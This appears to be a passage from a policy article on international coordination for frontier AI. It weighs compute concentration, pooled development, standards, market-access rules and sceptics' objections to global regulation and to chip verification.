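An agreement on frontier AI would need very few members. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China had about 15%. The Netherlands and Taiwan also matter, because the main supplier of advanced chipmaking machines is Dutch and the main manufacturer of the chips is Taiwanese. But no agreement would work without the United States, and Trump has refused to slow development.

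A November 2025 blueprint by Yoshua Bengio and several European and Canadian research groups, which the Paris Peace Forum (2025) supports, calls for countries with less computing power to pool computers, data and researchers and develop advanced AI together. This would reduce their dependence on American companies and might give them more influence in negotiations, but it could also add a competitor to the AI race.

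Standards are less ambitious, but governments can start on them now. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has asked AISI to work with industry on new international standards and will make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad. A standard sets out how a developer should run a test or report an incident, so that several countries can accept the same evidence. The EU's postponed high-risk rules show the risk of making a law depend on an unfinished standard.

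Market-access rules require no negotiation. A country or bloc with a large market sets conditions, and foreign companies must meet them to sell there. Foreign DNA suppliers, for example, may have to comply with American rules if they want American customers. The EU already sets such conditions for general-purpose AI models. This approach works well for products but affects internal tests only indirectly. Trade pressure can also weaken the rules. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital regulations he considered unfair to American companies.

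### The case against global rules

In Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Some of the sceptics' reasons are nonpartisan. A worldwide rule needs the consent of governments that would like to use AI for surveillance or censorship, and they may demand changes in return. A global body may also be as slow to correct a bad rule as it was to adopt it. If Geneva's consensus requirement applied to a computing threshold, one country could keep an outdated one in force for years.

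Verification also brings dangers. A system that can locate every advanced chip gives its operator a lot of information about other countries' industries, and one that can also disable chips gives the operator power over those countries. Baker and colleagues, who support verification, want safeguards to keep operators from abusing these capabilities.

The most serious objection is that democracies might keep an agreement that others secretly break, as the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention. This is a strong argument against agreeing to halt AI training before inspectors can detect hidden runs, but a weak one against sharing incident reports or screening DNA.

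Sceptics can also argue that national law would achieve more. Most leading AI companies are American, so a single act of Congress would bind more of them than any treaty the United States refuses to join. But it wouldn't bind Z.ai or other Chinese developers.
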